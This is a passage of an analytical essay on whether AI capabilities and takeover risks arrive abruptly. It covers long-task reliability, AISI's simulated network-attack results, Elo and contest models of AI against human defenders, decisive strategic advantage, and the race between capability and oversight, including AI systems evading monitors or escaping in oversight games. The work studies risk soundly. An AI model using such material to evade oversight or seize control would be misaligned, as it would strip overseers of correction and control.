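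Writing out the reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful without it, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. At a success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, these results would imply a per-step reliability of about 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in the number of additions. But adding up numbers is an artificial task with only one correct path, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

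*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a continuous version of p^n for more realistic tasks. It assumes that an AI system has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons only a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so success rates fall more gradually with task length than they would if the risk were constant. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

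*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao of the random-seed experiments) argues that this conclusion does not follow from the curve. Even if the risk stayed constant during each task, it would differ between tasks. The long tasks that a system completes would mostly be the easy ones, so the average risk would appear to decline with task length. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao shows that no curve of this kind, however well measured, can rule out a risk that rises during a task.

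Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If failures were random slips, a system would often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the system either succeeded every time or failed every time. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Systems mostly either can do a task or cannot. Zhao's own analysis counts against a declining risk of failure for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the times humans took. Those times may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI.

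The same data give a rough idea of how much faster success can rise on a single task than on average across all tasks of its length. On METR's logistic curve, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, average success rises from 10% to 90% while the horizon grows 81-fold, which takes about a year and a half at a doubling time of 89 days. Zhao describes how the risk of failure changes during a task with a number k, which is 1 when the risk is constant and higher when it rises. Published averages from METR's repeated runs correspond to a k of about 1.6. At that value, success on a single task makes the same rise while the horizon grows only sevenfold, which takes about eight months. This estimate assumes that progress stretches the feasible length of every task by the same factor, which nobody has shown.

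### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI points out that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

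If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean succeeding at each step about 96.3% of the time, and a 60% rate would mean about 98.4% (the 32nd roots of 0.3 and 0.6). A gain of about two percentage points per step would have been enough to double the completion rate.

These figures are only an illustration, because ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time.

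There is also weak evidence that a few late steps are much harder than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed an average of 16 steps. If each attempt ended at the first failure and all steps were equally hard, that average would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step and about 22% for the whole task. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail only about 9% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did not finish in any of its ten attempts.

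AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a similar pattern. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If a single step is the obstacle, a model that learns it could go from never finishing the task to finishing it 73% of the time, assuming 99% reliability on each of the other 31 steps. If the obstacle is keeping a long plan going, the completion rate should rise more gradually.

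The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Because an attack has to succeed at every step, defenders could stop most attacks even if they missed most of the steps. If they had an independent 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step (an invented figure), a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

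The formula p^n assumes that a task fails at the first mistake, but most real tasks don't. People notice errors and go back, and AI systems increasingly do so too. The arithmetic suggests that correcting errors often makes the curve steeper rather than gentler.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration of error correction. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. Even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

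Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so the model never had to work through a long history. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away very long or badly formatted answers, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without any errors.

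If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the answer that leads by k votes is correct with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 99% and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. If p is below 50%, voting raises the error rate, because the wrong answer usually wins.

Voting lets a less reliable model complete the task, so the task is completed sooner. It also makes the transition narrower. For the million-move puzzle with k = 3, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate of single answers falls from about 1.3% to 0.46%, roughly a threefold drop. Without voting, the same rise requires a 22-fold drop. If error rates halved every 89 days, the transition would take about four months with voting and 13 without. The transition is also narrower for a task that can tolerate a few errors. If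 a long task can succeed with three errors but not four, the error rate has to fall only about fourfold to raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%.

All this depends on errors being largely independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. But in the full solution, one difficult move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, which usually isn't done for real tasks. The unanimous results in METR's data suggest that on harder tasks a system tends to fail repeatedly at the same thing, which voting cannot fix.

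Partial success is a better reason to expect gradual change. In AISI's test, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22, so anyone who tracked the average could see progress before the first complete run. The damage from an attack may also grow with each step instead of depending on the last one. In data theft, for example, half the files are still worth something. But taking control from people who can otherwise shut the system down is closer to all or nothing.

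### The last skill to arrive

Taking over might also require several skills, such as escaping from the developer's computers, persuading people, designing viruses and doing AI research. Some people who expect sudden danger argue that none of these skills has to be far beyond the best humans, and that all of them depend on general ability, so they should appear at about the same time. Developers who make an ordinary improvement to a model might then add the last skill it needs without realising it.

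How abruptly a takeover would become possible depends on when each skill becomes reliable. Suppose a takeover needs four skills to work on the same attempt, and the reliability of each follows a logistic curve, taking 12 months to rise from 10% to 90%. The chance that all four work is the product of their reliabilities.

| Arrival of the four skills | Time for the full set to go from 10% to 90% | Time from the first skill at 10% to the full set at 90% |
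|---|---|---|
| All together | About 9 months | About 16 months |
| One each year | About 12 months | About 48 months |

When the skills are perfectly correlated, the transition to having all of them is about a quarter narrower than the transition for any one of them. When they arrive far apart, the date depends almost entirely on the slowest skill, and the full set arrives about as abruptly as that skill does. The time available for warning differs more, and is three times as long when the skills arrive separately.

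AISI's results suggest that related skills arrive at similar but not identical times. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. On the long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few long simulations. The first successes on AISI's expert-level short exercises came in April 2025, so testers had about a year to study some of the skills involved before any model completed the 32-step attack.

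That year is an example of what critics of the puzzle argument hope for. They expect skills to arrive at different times, so that researchers can study each one while it is still harmless. Defenders reply that researchers can only study the skills they know to look for. For instance, models have become fairly good at getting round other models' safeguards, although nobody trained them specifically to do that. A delay also lets the other skills keep improving, so a system would have a stronger set of skills when the last one arrived. If the missing skill were AI research, its arrival could help a system repair its remaining weaknesses. It is also unclear what people would do if they learned that a model was, say, superhumanly persuasive.

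The reply about delay is weaker than it looks. If one skill clearly lags behind, developers know which missing skill keeps their systems from being dangerous, and they can watch for it or avoid training it. But this only works if they know which skills a takeover needs.

### When the missing piece is access

The last thing a system needs to complete a task may be permission to act rather than another skill. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) separates a system's intelligence (I) from its knowledge (K) and its control (C), the set of actions it is able and permitted to carry out. Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and expresses their combined effect on the world as IKC + KC + C. Every term contains C, so even a highly intelligent system has no effect if it cannot act.

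If K is 0.9 and C is 0.1, raising I from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the total from about 0.20 to 0.27. Then raising C from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the total ninefold, to about 2.4. The formula is smooth and has no threshold. Luuk adds thresholds separately, in a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe. In that chain, a system becomes catastrophically competent once its knowledge and control have both passed a critical level.

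Luuk uses this chain to argue that a fast catastrophe is less likely than many people think, since one slow link is enough to prevent it. New knowledge of the physical world requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain and 9.4 in a digital one. This difference largely reflects Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. A more informative result is that, in the digital domain, requiring authorisation at a few points cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

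Luuk accepts that the chain can be fast if the work is purely digital. It can also be fast if the knowledge already exists and a powerful system, such as one that controls machinery, is behind a narrow authorisation barrier. In the second case, only permission is missing, and permissions can change in a day. A company might improve a model for years while restricting what it can do, then give it broad access to its computers. The model would be no more skilled than the day before, but far more could go wrong. This jump is easy to foresee when people grant the access themselves, unlike the arrival of a skill. It is harder to foresee if the system obtains access without permission.

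### People who fill the gaps

Another objection is that AI systems can have large effects without a complete set of skills, because people do whatever the AI cannot. If scientific research consists of 100 tasks and AI can do five of them, people do the other 95. Later, AI does 15. Research speeds up as AI does more of the tasks, but AI never suddenly takes over the work, and automating the last task adds little.

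How much automating the last task adds depends on how much faster AI is than people. Suppose research consists of 100 tasks that take people equal amounts of time and must be done one after another. If AI does a share f of them r times as fast as people, research goes 1/((1 − f) + f/r) times as fast as before. When AI is ten times as fast, automating 99 tasks speeds up research 9.2-fold, and automating the last one raises this to tenfold. When AI is a thousand times as fast, automating 99 tasks gives a 91-fold speedup, and automating the last one raises it to a thousandfold. Having people do the tasks AI can't therefore smooths the change well as long as they are not a severe bottleneck. Rearranging the work so that less of it has to wait for people could make the jump smaller.

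The objection also assumes that people want the work to succeed. They will gladly fill gaps in scientific research, but few would knowingly do so in a plan to take power away from them. An AI system that needed human help would have to deceive, pay or persuade people, and each of these requires another skill and could fail. But people who want to misuse AI will fill its gaps willingly. In AISI's test, people directed the model to attack and gave it network access, so it did not have to get in by itself. With such help, some of the danger arrives while AI systems still lack important skills.

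People who do the steps that haven't been automated can also notice when something is wrong. Someone who still has to approve an experiment or order the materials can ask what the experiment is for. Automating the last of these steps may hardly speed up the work, but it removes the last person who could stop it.

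## Contests decided by relative strength

The million-move puzzle is equally hard for everyone because there is no opponent. Many attempts to gain or keep control would instead be contests, in which the difficulty depends on the opponent's strength. A hacker has to beat a network's defenders, and a system that resists a shutdown has to beat the people trying to switch it off. If the weaker side improves steadily and the other doesn't, it can go from usually losing to usually winning without any sudden jump in ability. Chess is the best example to study, because decades of rated games show how fast computers improved and how much a given advantage in strength raises the chance of winning.

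### What a rating gap means

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This formula is the logistic function again, with a steepness of (ln 10)/400. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half, so an expected score of 90% can include some draws. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 400 points above the opponent has one of about 91%. The expected score rises from 10% to 90% as d goes from about −382 to +382, so the transition width is about 763 points.

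In the essay *Horses* (December 2025), the AI researcher Andy Jones uses chess to argue that steady progress can bring a sudden reversal. Jones writes that chess computers improved by 50 Elo points a year, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers to losing 90% within ten years. But at 50 points a year the reversal would take about 15 years, and a ten-year reversal would require about 76 points a year. Ten years of progress at Jones's rate would move a grandmaster's expected score only from about 81% to 19%.

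The historical ratings support Jones's rate better than the ten-year figure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that a program in 1957 was rated about 800, the level of a human beginner, though it warns that its sources for the early years are weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human at 2851. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558. The best program's rating therefore rose by an average of 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 afterwards. If ratings rose steadily within each period, the best program's expected score against a player rated 2851 went from 10% in about 1996 to 90% in about 2013, a change that took about 17 years. For the 39 years before that, such a player would have scored more than 90% against the best program.

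Some decades could bring faster progress. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best ratings from 1984 to 2018 lie close to a straight line, apart from the one discontinuity already mentioned. The page dates that jump to 2008 and estimates it at about four years of progress. It coincided with both a better program and faster test computers. A decade that included this jump might have brought 14 years' worth of progress, or 700 points at Jones's rate, and moved the human's score from 88% to 12%.

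In 1997, early in the transition, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, and many people took this as the moment when machines overtook humans at chess. AI Impacts points out that the result does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating, and six games are too few to settle the question. The best programs now have ratings above 3600, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At his record rating, Carlsen could expect to score less than two points in 100 games against such a program.

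How abrupt the change was also depends on which people computers are compared with. More than 2,000 points separate a beginner from Carlsen, so at 50 points a year computers needed about 40 years to overtake everyone, but only about 15 to go from losing most games against any one player to winning most of them. For loss of control, the relevant opponent is the strongest defence people can organise, not the average person.

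The reversal is much sharper in a long match than in a single game. Suppose a match goes to whoever wins most of 101 games, there are no draws, and the games are independent. A player's chance of winning the match then rises from 10% to 90% as they gain about 90 rating points on their opponent, which takes less than two years at 50 points a year. The likely winner of a war or a hacking campaign that consists of many independent engagements could switch just as quickly, even though the odds in each engagement barely change.

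In the case of the horses in Jones's title, engines improved slowly for about two centuries, and then most American horses disappeared within a few decades. This differs slightly from a direct contest, because each farmer compares what a horse and a tractor cost for the same work and switches when the tractor becomes the better buy. The speed of the change depends on how much costs differ from one farmer to another and how soon farmers replace their animals, and Elo's formula includes neither factor.

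### How sharply resources decide a contest

Economists who study wars, lawsuits and election campaigns use a more general formula, called a contest success function. In its ratio form, one side's chance of winning is x^m/(x^m + y^m), where x is that side's resources, y is its opponent's, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. Raising the chance from 10% to 90% requires x/y to grow by a factor of 81^(1/m), so the reversal is sharper when m is larger.

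Elo ratings follow the same formula on a logarithmic scale. If a tenfold increase in some resource adds c points to a player's rating, then m is c/400. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) used this relation to measure m for programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. In Connect Four and Pentago, m was 0.55 for training compute and about 0.88 for neural network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling for Oware and checkers, though in some games only over part of the range.

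*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes an earlier, similar experiment with Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Andy Jones trained about 200 models and found that ten times as much computing power added about 500 points, which corresponds to an m of about 1.3. Jones summarized this as a two-thirds chance of beating an opponent with half the computing power, which would strictly mean an m of 1. The m would also be 1 if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won.

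Chess programs gain less from extra speed. *The new chess world champion* (2014) estimates that each doubling of speed adds about 30 rating points, down from 50 a decade earlier. These figures imply an m of roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

| Contest and resource | m | Expected score with twice the resource | Growth in x/y for 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, speed (2014 estimate) | 0.25 | 54% | Over 40 million-fold |
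| Connect Four and Pentago, training compute | 0.55 | 59% | About 3,000-fold |
| Connect Four and Pentago, network size | 0.88 | 65% | About 150-fold |
| Hex, training compute | 1.3 | 71% | About 29-fold |
| Invented example | 4 | 94% | 3-fold |

Even among board games, m varies about fivefold, and the required growth in resources varies by a factor of more than a million. Neumann and Gros could not explain why their values were so much lower than the value for Hex. They suggest that the game or the network design may be responsible.

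The formula also has limits within games. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors and may be false of hackers who specialise in different kinds of targets. Strength also stops growing near perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect player, and making them bigger no longer helped. If some defences are similarly close to perfect, an attacker may never overcome them, however strong it becomes.

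The chance of winning may depend on something other than the ratio of resources. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasts the ratio form with a difference form, in which only the gap x − y matters and the chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))). Suppose one side has 100 units and the other 90, and both then grow tenfold. In the ratio form with m = 2, the stronger side's chance stays at 55%. In the difference form with k = 0.05, it rises from 62% to more than 99%. If the difference form is right, growth that keeps the ratio between two sides constant can still abruptly change their chances of winning.

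Economists have not settled which form is better. Hwang notes that the choice can drastically change a conflict model's predictions, and has estimated both forms from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. *On the Production of Victory* (2002) studies the causes of success in battles from 1600 to 1973. Such estimates are difficult because a contest function gives a probability of winning, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) explain, while observers see only who won. They therefore need many comparable contests, and a conflict between people and AI systems has no precedents.

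No one seems to have measured m for cyber operations or persuasion either. AISI's simulated attack tests models against a network without active defenders, so it doesn't show how their chances depend on an opponent's strength. To estimate m, researchers would have to test attackers of many different strengths against defenders of many different strengths. An experiment that compares one model with human persuaders gives only one point on the curve, which isn't enough to estimate its slope. Attack and defence may not even be measurable on the same scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that one model may help attackers by finding vulnerabilities while a different model helps defenders by writing patches.

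The structure of a contest can matter as much as m. Suppose an attacker must win 32 separate contests, each with an m of 1. The attacker then needs 13 times the defender's strength for a 10% chance of success and about 300 times for a 90% chance. If the attacker instead needs to win only one of the 32, about a 300th of the defender's strength gives a 10% chance and a 13th gives a 90% chance. In both cases, going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes a 23-fold increase in relative strength, compared with 81-fold for a single contest. But the strength needed for a 50% chance differs between the two cases by a factor of about 2,000.

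### How long a lead has to be

A decisive strategic advantage means having enough power to take over in a contest against everyone else. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote to *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that there may not be one particular system that is the first to have it. Each system in a series might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last. How quickly that chance rises depends on how fast the leader's strength grows relative to its opponents'.

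Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual progress could still give one party such an advantage. Kokotajlo imagined Elo ratings for countries at war and guessed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points ahead of the whole world of 30 years earlier. For instance, one modern warship could have defeated entire fleets of an older type. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years to about four months might be enough.

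Kokotajlo, who disclaims any expertise in history, makes clear that these ratings are impressions. Taken at face value, they imply growth of at least 13 points a year. If the opponent's rating did not change, growth 10 times as fast would complete a 763-point reversal in six years, and growth 100 times as fast would complete it in seven months.

The usual objection to the idea that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage was that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would only have to keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. The project with the largest stock of secret discoveries would then be ahead of every other, even if it produced only a small share of all new ideas. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain such an advantage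 in this way.

Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If strength grows by 50 points a year, a one-year lead equals 50 points and gives an expected score of 57%. If growth speeds up to 500 points a year and the lead stays at one year, it equals 500 points and gives an expected score of 95%. But acceleration tends to shorten the lead, because when everyone discovers things ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

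The review compares two projects to cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows while the gap in seconds stays constant. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, representing published research, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks. The more the leading project relies on published research, the harder it is for that project to turn a general acceleration into an advantage.

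Kokotajlo still thinks that leads of this length are common in technology and would be decisive if they lasted. He also thinks that a company with 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage. It might do so without a war, by taking over a government through lobbying and political campaigning. A commenter adds that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agrees, but doesn't know whether this is enough to offset the shrinking of leads.

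### Opponents that improve too

The main objection to the chess example is that human players hardly improved. AI Impacts suggests that top players have learned from chess programs, yet the record human rating rose by only 31 points after 2006, while the best program gained more than 650. Outside chess, people can use AI directly instead of just learning from it. For example, the defenders of a network can use the same models as its attackers.

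In Elo's formula, only the difference between the ratings affects the odds. If attackers and defenders both gain 50 points a year, the odds never change. If attackers gain 50 and defenders gain 40, the reversal takes about 76 years instead of 15. Steady progress in AI therefore produces an abrupt change only if the benefits go mainly to one side, or if something suddenly stops the other side from using them.

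Defenders with smaller budgets could still fall behind. Fogelson and colleagues compare leading models, whose developers spend exponentially more on training over time, with models trained on a constant budget, which still benefit from better hardware and methods. They prove that if a performance measure has an upper limit and never falls with more computing power, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to zero, though it may widen first. The share of chess games won against humans is such a measure, and even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion.

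Suppose the leader's advantage in effective computing power over a cheaper model doubles every year. Suppose also that m is 0.55, as in Connect Four, but that perfect play sets no limit. After ten years, both models might beat every human, yet the leader would score 98% in a contest between them. As Fogelson and colleagues note, even a tiny advantage can be enough to win when the whole reward goes to whoever is best. The spread of capable models therefore does not by itself give defenders one that can match the strongest.

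Several weaker systems can restrain a strong one if they act together. Suppose there are 11 equally strong AI systems, m is 2, and the strengths of systems on the same side add up. One system against the other ten has a 1% chance of winning. Four against seven have a 25% chance, and seven against four have a 75% chance. A single rebel is therefore very likely to lose, but the odds change quickly once about half the systems have switched sides.

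This protection fails if the systems share aims or errors. If each of the 11 had a 10% chance of a flaw that would turn it against people, and the flaws were independent, the chance that at least six had one would be about 0.03%. If the flaws all came from the same cause, such as a training method that every developer uses, the chance would be 10%. Copies of one model offer even less protection. Carlsmith counts copies with the same goals as a single agent, so running a million of them does not provide a million independent checks.

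In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith divides decisive strategic advantage into four types, and only one of them requires a single system to outmatch everyone else:

- Unilateral: one AI system could take over without help from other AI systems.
- Coordination: a group of systems could take over together, and its members are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation: people would lose power if enough systems sought it within a short period, even without coordinating.
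- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if they did so over a long period.

Carlsmith proposes preventing the unilateral type by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. But if that strength comes from other AI systems, those systems may together hold an advantage of the second type. A superhuman hacker, for example, might force people to rely on superhuman AI defenders. Cutting off private communication between systems would make coordination harder, though Carlsmith doubts this would work on highly superintelligent ones. People could also rely less on AI agents, for instance by using tools whose properties they can check, or technologies that favour defence.

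AI systems' bids for power could be correlated even if the systems cannot communicate. A war or natural disaster might weaken people's defences and give many systems the same opportunity at once, though whether they took it would depend on their choices rather than their strength. One system's open bid for power could also lead other systems to make their own, either because it creates disorder or because they expect to share in its success. Long-term correlation is easier to avoid than short-term correlation because people have more time to notice and correct each case.

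Critics think this reasoning assumes too much about future AI. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that nobody worries about millions of phone assistants conspiring to give wrong directions, and argues that only careful study of real systems can show how they will behave. Carlsmith replies that today's assistants cannot coordinate in threatening ways, but accepts that people may well understand AI systems well enough by the time such systems can. Fogelson and colleagues frame the disagreement as whether the least aligned system or the average one matters more. If one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, the least aligned one matters, and the spread of powerful models is alarming. But the spread may be protective if good systems can combine to restrain bad ones, in which case the average matters more.

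Even a lasting balance between AI systems would not necessarily keep people in control. Another commenter expects that people could lose control before AI systems gain a decisive advantage, because improvements in AI favour arrangements with less human supervision.

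## The race between capability and oversight

AI systems could escape correction without winning an open conflict if people can no longer notice what the systems do wrong and fix it in time. Capability and oversight can both improve steadily. But if capability improves faster, oversight that catches nearly every harmful act will eventually catch very few. A simple model shows how long that change would take.

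### Two growing curves

Suppose capability grows exponentially at a rate of g a year and oversight at a lower rate, h, on scales that make them equal at time zero. After t years, the ratio of oversight to capability is e^(−(g − h)t). Suppose also that the odds of oversight succeeding, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are the k-th power of this ratio. This is the ratio form of a contest again, with k in place of m. The chance of success is then

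P(t) = 1/(1 + e^(k(g − h)t)).

This is a falling logistic curve with steepness k(g − h), so its transition width is 2(ln 9)/(k(g − h)), or about 4.39/(k(g − h)) years.

| k | g − h (per year) | Time from 99% to 90% success | Time from 90% to 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5 months | 9 months |

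The same mechanism can take most of a decade or less than a year. In the first row, capability grows relative to oversight by a factor of 1.65 a year, and a government would have time to notice and pass several laws. In the last row, the factor is 4.5, and the whole change could happen while a government is drafting a single law.

Nobody has measured k or g − h for real oversight. METR's time horizons show that large differences in growth rates are possible. A doubling time of 89 days corresponds to a growth rate of about 2.8 a year, and the older doubling time of seven months corresponds to about 1.2. If capability grew at the newer rate and oversight at the older one, the difference would be about 1.7 a year. However, a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard to oversee.

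The starting lead affects when the transition happens but not how long it takes. Doubling the initial level of oversight delays the crossing by (ln 2)/(g − h), which is about 17 months when g − h is 0.5 per year and 5.5 months when it is 1.5 per year.

The result also depends on how many harmful acts oversight has to catch. If an AI system makes 1,000 independent attempts and one success is enough, oversight has to catch all of them. The transition then takes about 3.1/(k(g − h)) years, roughly 30% less than for a single attempt, and comes much earlier. The chance of catching every attempt falls to 50% about 14.5 years before the curves cross in the slow case and about 15 months before in the fast one.

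On the other hand, a company that uses AI for many kinds of work has a separate race between capability and oversight in each one. If oversight falls behind in different kinds of work years apart, its average quality declines gradually, just as AI overtakes people gradually when it passes them at different tasks in different years.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight changes with capability by having AI models oversee each other in four games. In each game, one model plays the overseer and another tries to defeat it. Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

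The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They assumed a relation with three straight segments. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all and its game rating is flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, and then it is flat again. The results for a simple counting game showed all three segments, though some weaker models did not fit well.

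| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from general ability | Nested success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers | 9.4% |

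In three of the four games, equal gains in general ability favour the overseer, so oversight in those games would get easier as all models improved, provided the overseers kept up. The exception is Backdoor Code, where stronger opponents were better at producing flaws that worked, but no more likely to get a working flaw past the overseer.

The percentages in the table come from a calculation about nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so adding steps narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the model it oversees but also adds more chances to fail.

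Whether nesting helps depends on which side has the advantage when the overseer and the model are equally able. Suppose ratings in the oversight game rise point for point with general ability, and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. If equally able players are evenly matched, oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two, so nesting makes it less reliable. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 58% with two.

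The 51.7% success rate for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so all four figures for a 400-point gap assume that linear trends continue beyond the data.

The experiments tested single steps of oversight, not chains. In a real chain, an error in one step could make the next more likely to fail, or a later check could correct the error. The opponents misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. In Debate, the two debaters always argued against each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. No people acted as overseers, and nobody used lessons from one game to improve the defences in the next.

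A good chance of keeping control in each round may not be enough over many rounds, because the risk compounds as it does over the steps of a long task. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life, which is how long it takes for the chance of still having control to halve. If each round has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly, the half-life is 69 rounds. That is 69 years with one round a year, but less than six years with one a month. Faster releases can therefore shorten the half-life in years even if no individual round becomes riskier.

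Oversight may also improve for reasons other than gains in general ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) measured how far nine language models fell short of the best possible performance as safety monitors. It found no sign that more capable models had smaller shortfalls, though a sample of nine could reveal only a strong relation. Telling models what to compare cut the average shortfall from 41 to 16 percentage points in the seven models tested with and without this instruction. Such an improvement could happen in a day, so oversight, like capability, can improve suddenly.

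There is little real-world evidence to compare with these experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols are methods for supervising systems that may be more skilled than their supervisors. The paper also reports no known research on how people could keep up with very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments produced by automated AI research.

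### When the overseers are also AI systems

In the two-curve model, how fast oversight grows does not depend on how well it is working. But AI companies increasingly rely on AI to build their monitoring tools, so if some of that AI stops cooperating, they have less help building them. In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of this feedback loop, written mainly by David Johnston with substantial help from AI systems.

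The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that a later, mature audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to successor systems. Cooperative labour is the rest, and it tends to pass on cooperation. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so one system can contribute to both pools.

Several processes change the size of the pools:

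- Leakage: people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, for instance through mistakes in training. The model has no leakage in the other direction.
- Propagation: each pool reproduces itself in the next generation.
- Detection: people and cooperative AI build up a stock of known problems.
- Repair: developers fix known problems at a constant rate, and only fixed problems reduce the uncooperative pool.
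- Evasion: the stock of problems that monitoring misses grows as AI work becomes larger and more complex, and uncooperative AI adds to it deliberately.

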